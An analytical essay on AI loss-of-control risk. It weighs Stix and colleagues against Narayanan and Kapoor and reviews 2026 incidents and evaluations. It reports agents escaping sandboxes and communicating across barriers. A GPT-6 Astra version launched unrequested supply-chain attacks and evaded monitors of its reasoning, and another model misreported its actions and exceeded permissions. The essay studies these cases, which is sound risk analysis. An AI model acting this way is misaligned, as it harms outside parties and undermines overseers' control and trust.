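Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. They give no probabilities.

The weakest step in Stix and colleagues' argument is the one from a fault to a loss of control. Their example of a pure malfunction is an old language model that, when asked about a rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Some fault of this kind is almost certain over a system's lifetime, but a disaster requires a fault that causes the system to use its access harmfully and to continue when people try to stop it. Misalignment fits that description better. But Stix and colleagues also claim that solving misalignment would not be enough, and that claim depends on harmful, persistent malfunctions being likely too.

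The claim that a loss of control will eventually happen also needs support. If the chance were 1% every year, the cumulative chance over a century would be 63%. If it started at 1% and halved each year as safeguards improved, the cumulative chance would stay below 2% no matter how many years passed. The claim therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the danger grows.

Stix and colleagues' diagram of possible futures has one branch where no fault ever occurs and another that leads to a loss of control, either immediately or later. Futures in which faults occur but safeguards always contain them fall under "later". The diagram therefore doesn't show lasting containment as a separate outcome, although they accept that containment could in theory last. They base their claim that most pathways end badly on the number of branches, which is little evidence of how likely each one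 is.

The claim that access will widen has better support. Stein found that tools letting agents make payments have already spread quickly. AI companies already use agents heavily in AI research and development, which Stix and colleagues list among the settings where a malfunction could be most dangerous.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting organisations to use those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting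 sepsis looked accurate in development but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer safeguards at deployment because a model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They also argue that an AI system, however capable, can do serious harm only if it has power over something important. They expect organisations to demand evidence of how a system performs in less important work before granting it that power. Because some failures will still get through, they want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and repair damage.

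They don't think competition necessarily rewards carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the relatively cautious Waymo survived, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individual professionals already used chatbots in sensitive work without waiting for their institutions. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with members of the group. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built far more capable systems, but that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. That leaves them disagreeing mainly about timing.

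The incidents of 2026 show that slow adoption doesn't limit the risk from agents before they are deployed. Hospitals and insurers may be slow to adopt agents, but that doesn't slow a developer's training runs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's research systems. After its own incident in July, AISI warned that harm may arise when capable agents in internal research exceed their authorised scope, as quoted in Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

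The evidence better supports the case for resilience. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and PocketOS recovered its data from its hosting provider's backups, so neither company had to depend on the model behaving well.

### Do barriers weaken as models improve?

OpenAI's own tests are the most direct evidence that agents can find weaknesses in some barriers. After the Hugging Face attack, the company cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had agents look for ways out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

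Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws and decided to train its most advanced models with no internet access.

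This suggests that removing a connection is safer than filtering it, because a filter protects only while nobody finds a flaw in it. A refund agent has to read customers' messages, so a retailer can't remove all of its connections, but the retailer can keep the payment credential away from the agent and have its bank enforce the daily cap. Escaping the sandbox would then not by itself raise the cap.

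AISI published further evidence on 1 December. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their safeguards off:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
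| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In the test, models tried to break into a network rather than out of a sandbox, but a business that relies on its internal network to confine an agent needs many of the same protections. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects because one Windows protection was off, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security team was watching. A security team would have had hours to notice a typical attack.

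Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he advised organisations to remove unnecessary internet access, detect intrusions quickly, keep tested backups and make sure they can isolate compromised systems without stopping critical services. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. More capable models change how quickly organisations need to do it.

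### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

A barrier matters only if an agent tries to cross it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models tried in AISI's tests. The tests consisted of 100 simulated hacking exercises, each run five times. Each exercise named a permitted target, but earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the outside world, so the agents could not affect anything real.

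A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete, unrequested attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because AISI designed the scenarios to elicit the behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it. Nobody has measured how often ordinary tasks put an agent in a comparable position, but if one in 10,000 did, a rate of 29.2% would mean about 29 attacks per million tasks, before accounting for safeguards.

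The model may also have noticed signs that it was in a simulation, which Souly and colleagues think may explain some of the attacks. As a rough comparison, AISI's July tests on the live internet found unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%, compared with 6.3% for complete attacks in the simulation. The simulated rate may therefore be close to the real one for that model, but one run with unsanctioned actions is too few to establish a rate, and the two tests counted different things.

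The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect greater skill, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is almost five times as willing to attack. Some runs ended because the model failed at an intermediate step it tried, so a more skilled model would finish more attacks even if it were no more willing to start them. The harm to an outsider whose software the agent damages is the same either way, but better training might reduce willingness, while greater skill calls for stronger barriers.

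The deployment still seems to matter with a model this capable. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but an 8% failure rate is still too high for an instruction to replace an enforced boundary.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, which the older models never did. The harness always replied automatically, telling the model to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as permission. A harness that refused by default, or passed the question to a person, might have prevented many of the attacks, but it would not have prevented all of them because the model often attacked without asking.

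### How much should depend on the model's aims?

OpenAI's own tests of the same model were more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better on ordinary tasks and worse when it has an open connection and is stuck on a very hard task.

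OpenAI and AISI emphasise different protections. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for prevention, though it also monitors its models. Souly and colleagues conclude that protections beyond alignment, such as sandboxing and monitoring, are increasingly critical. AISI adds that these protections could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

A simple product shows why some researchers expect the model's aims to matter more over time:

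P(boundary crossed) = P(agent tries) × P(boundary fails | agent tries)

If a more capable model raises the chance that the boundary fails on each attempt from 1% to 5%, the number of attempts must fall by 80% to keep the risk the same. Halving the attempts, as OpenAI's flags suggest for ordinary tasks, would offset only a doubling of that chance, from 1% to 2%.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to prove that a model rarely tries. By the 3/n rule, a model that made no attempts in 54,000 representative tasks could still make about 56 attempts per million tasks.

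Monitoring can't settle whether these limits will keep working either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, mainly when researchers had instructed it to try. Such monitors may therefore work well against an agent that is careless about its limits but poorly against one that tries to hide something. Until there is better evidence about models' aims, it makes sense to rely on monitors least where the harm would be irreversible, and to withhold access instead.

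### Did competition prevent restriction in 2026?

Stix and colleagues assume that competition will eventually make restrictions too costly to keep. Developers restricted their models in the second half of 2026, which is some evidence against a strong version of this assumption.

| Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|
| After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests | It added checks before tests and classifiers that can stop an agent during them |
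| In August, OpenAI paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | It released the model in September |
| In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Training resumed after 11 days, without internet access |
| In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Raftari describes Anthropic's changes, and OpenAI announced its own August pause. The cancelled release is the most interesting case because OpenAI gave up a product over the model's behaviour. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission.

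But these restrictions were short, and most followed an incident. An 11-day pause is 3% of a year, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived about seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that competition hurried the release. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer hold back for a year while a rival took its customers, which would be a much harder test of such limits.

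Training without internet access is a more significant concession because it has no fixed end date, and OpenAI intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. But the rule covers only models in training, so it doesn't limit what released agents can reach when customers connect them to the web.

OpenAI also faced pressure to be more cautious. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar it from developing new models without additional safeguards. OpenAI apologised to Australia after its models accessed four government websites without authorisation, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The argument from competition tends to leave out the possibility that lawsuits and angry governments can make wide access expensive too.

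Outsiders have few ways to check such voluntary restrictions. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. Its restrictions also don't bind other developers. AISI found that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability may therefore delay its spread by only a few months. Whoever runs a downloaded model also decides what to connect it to.
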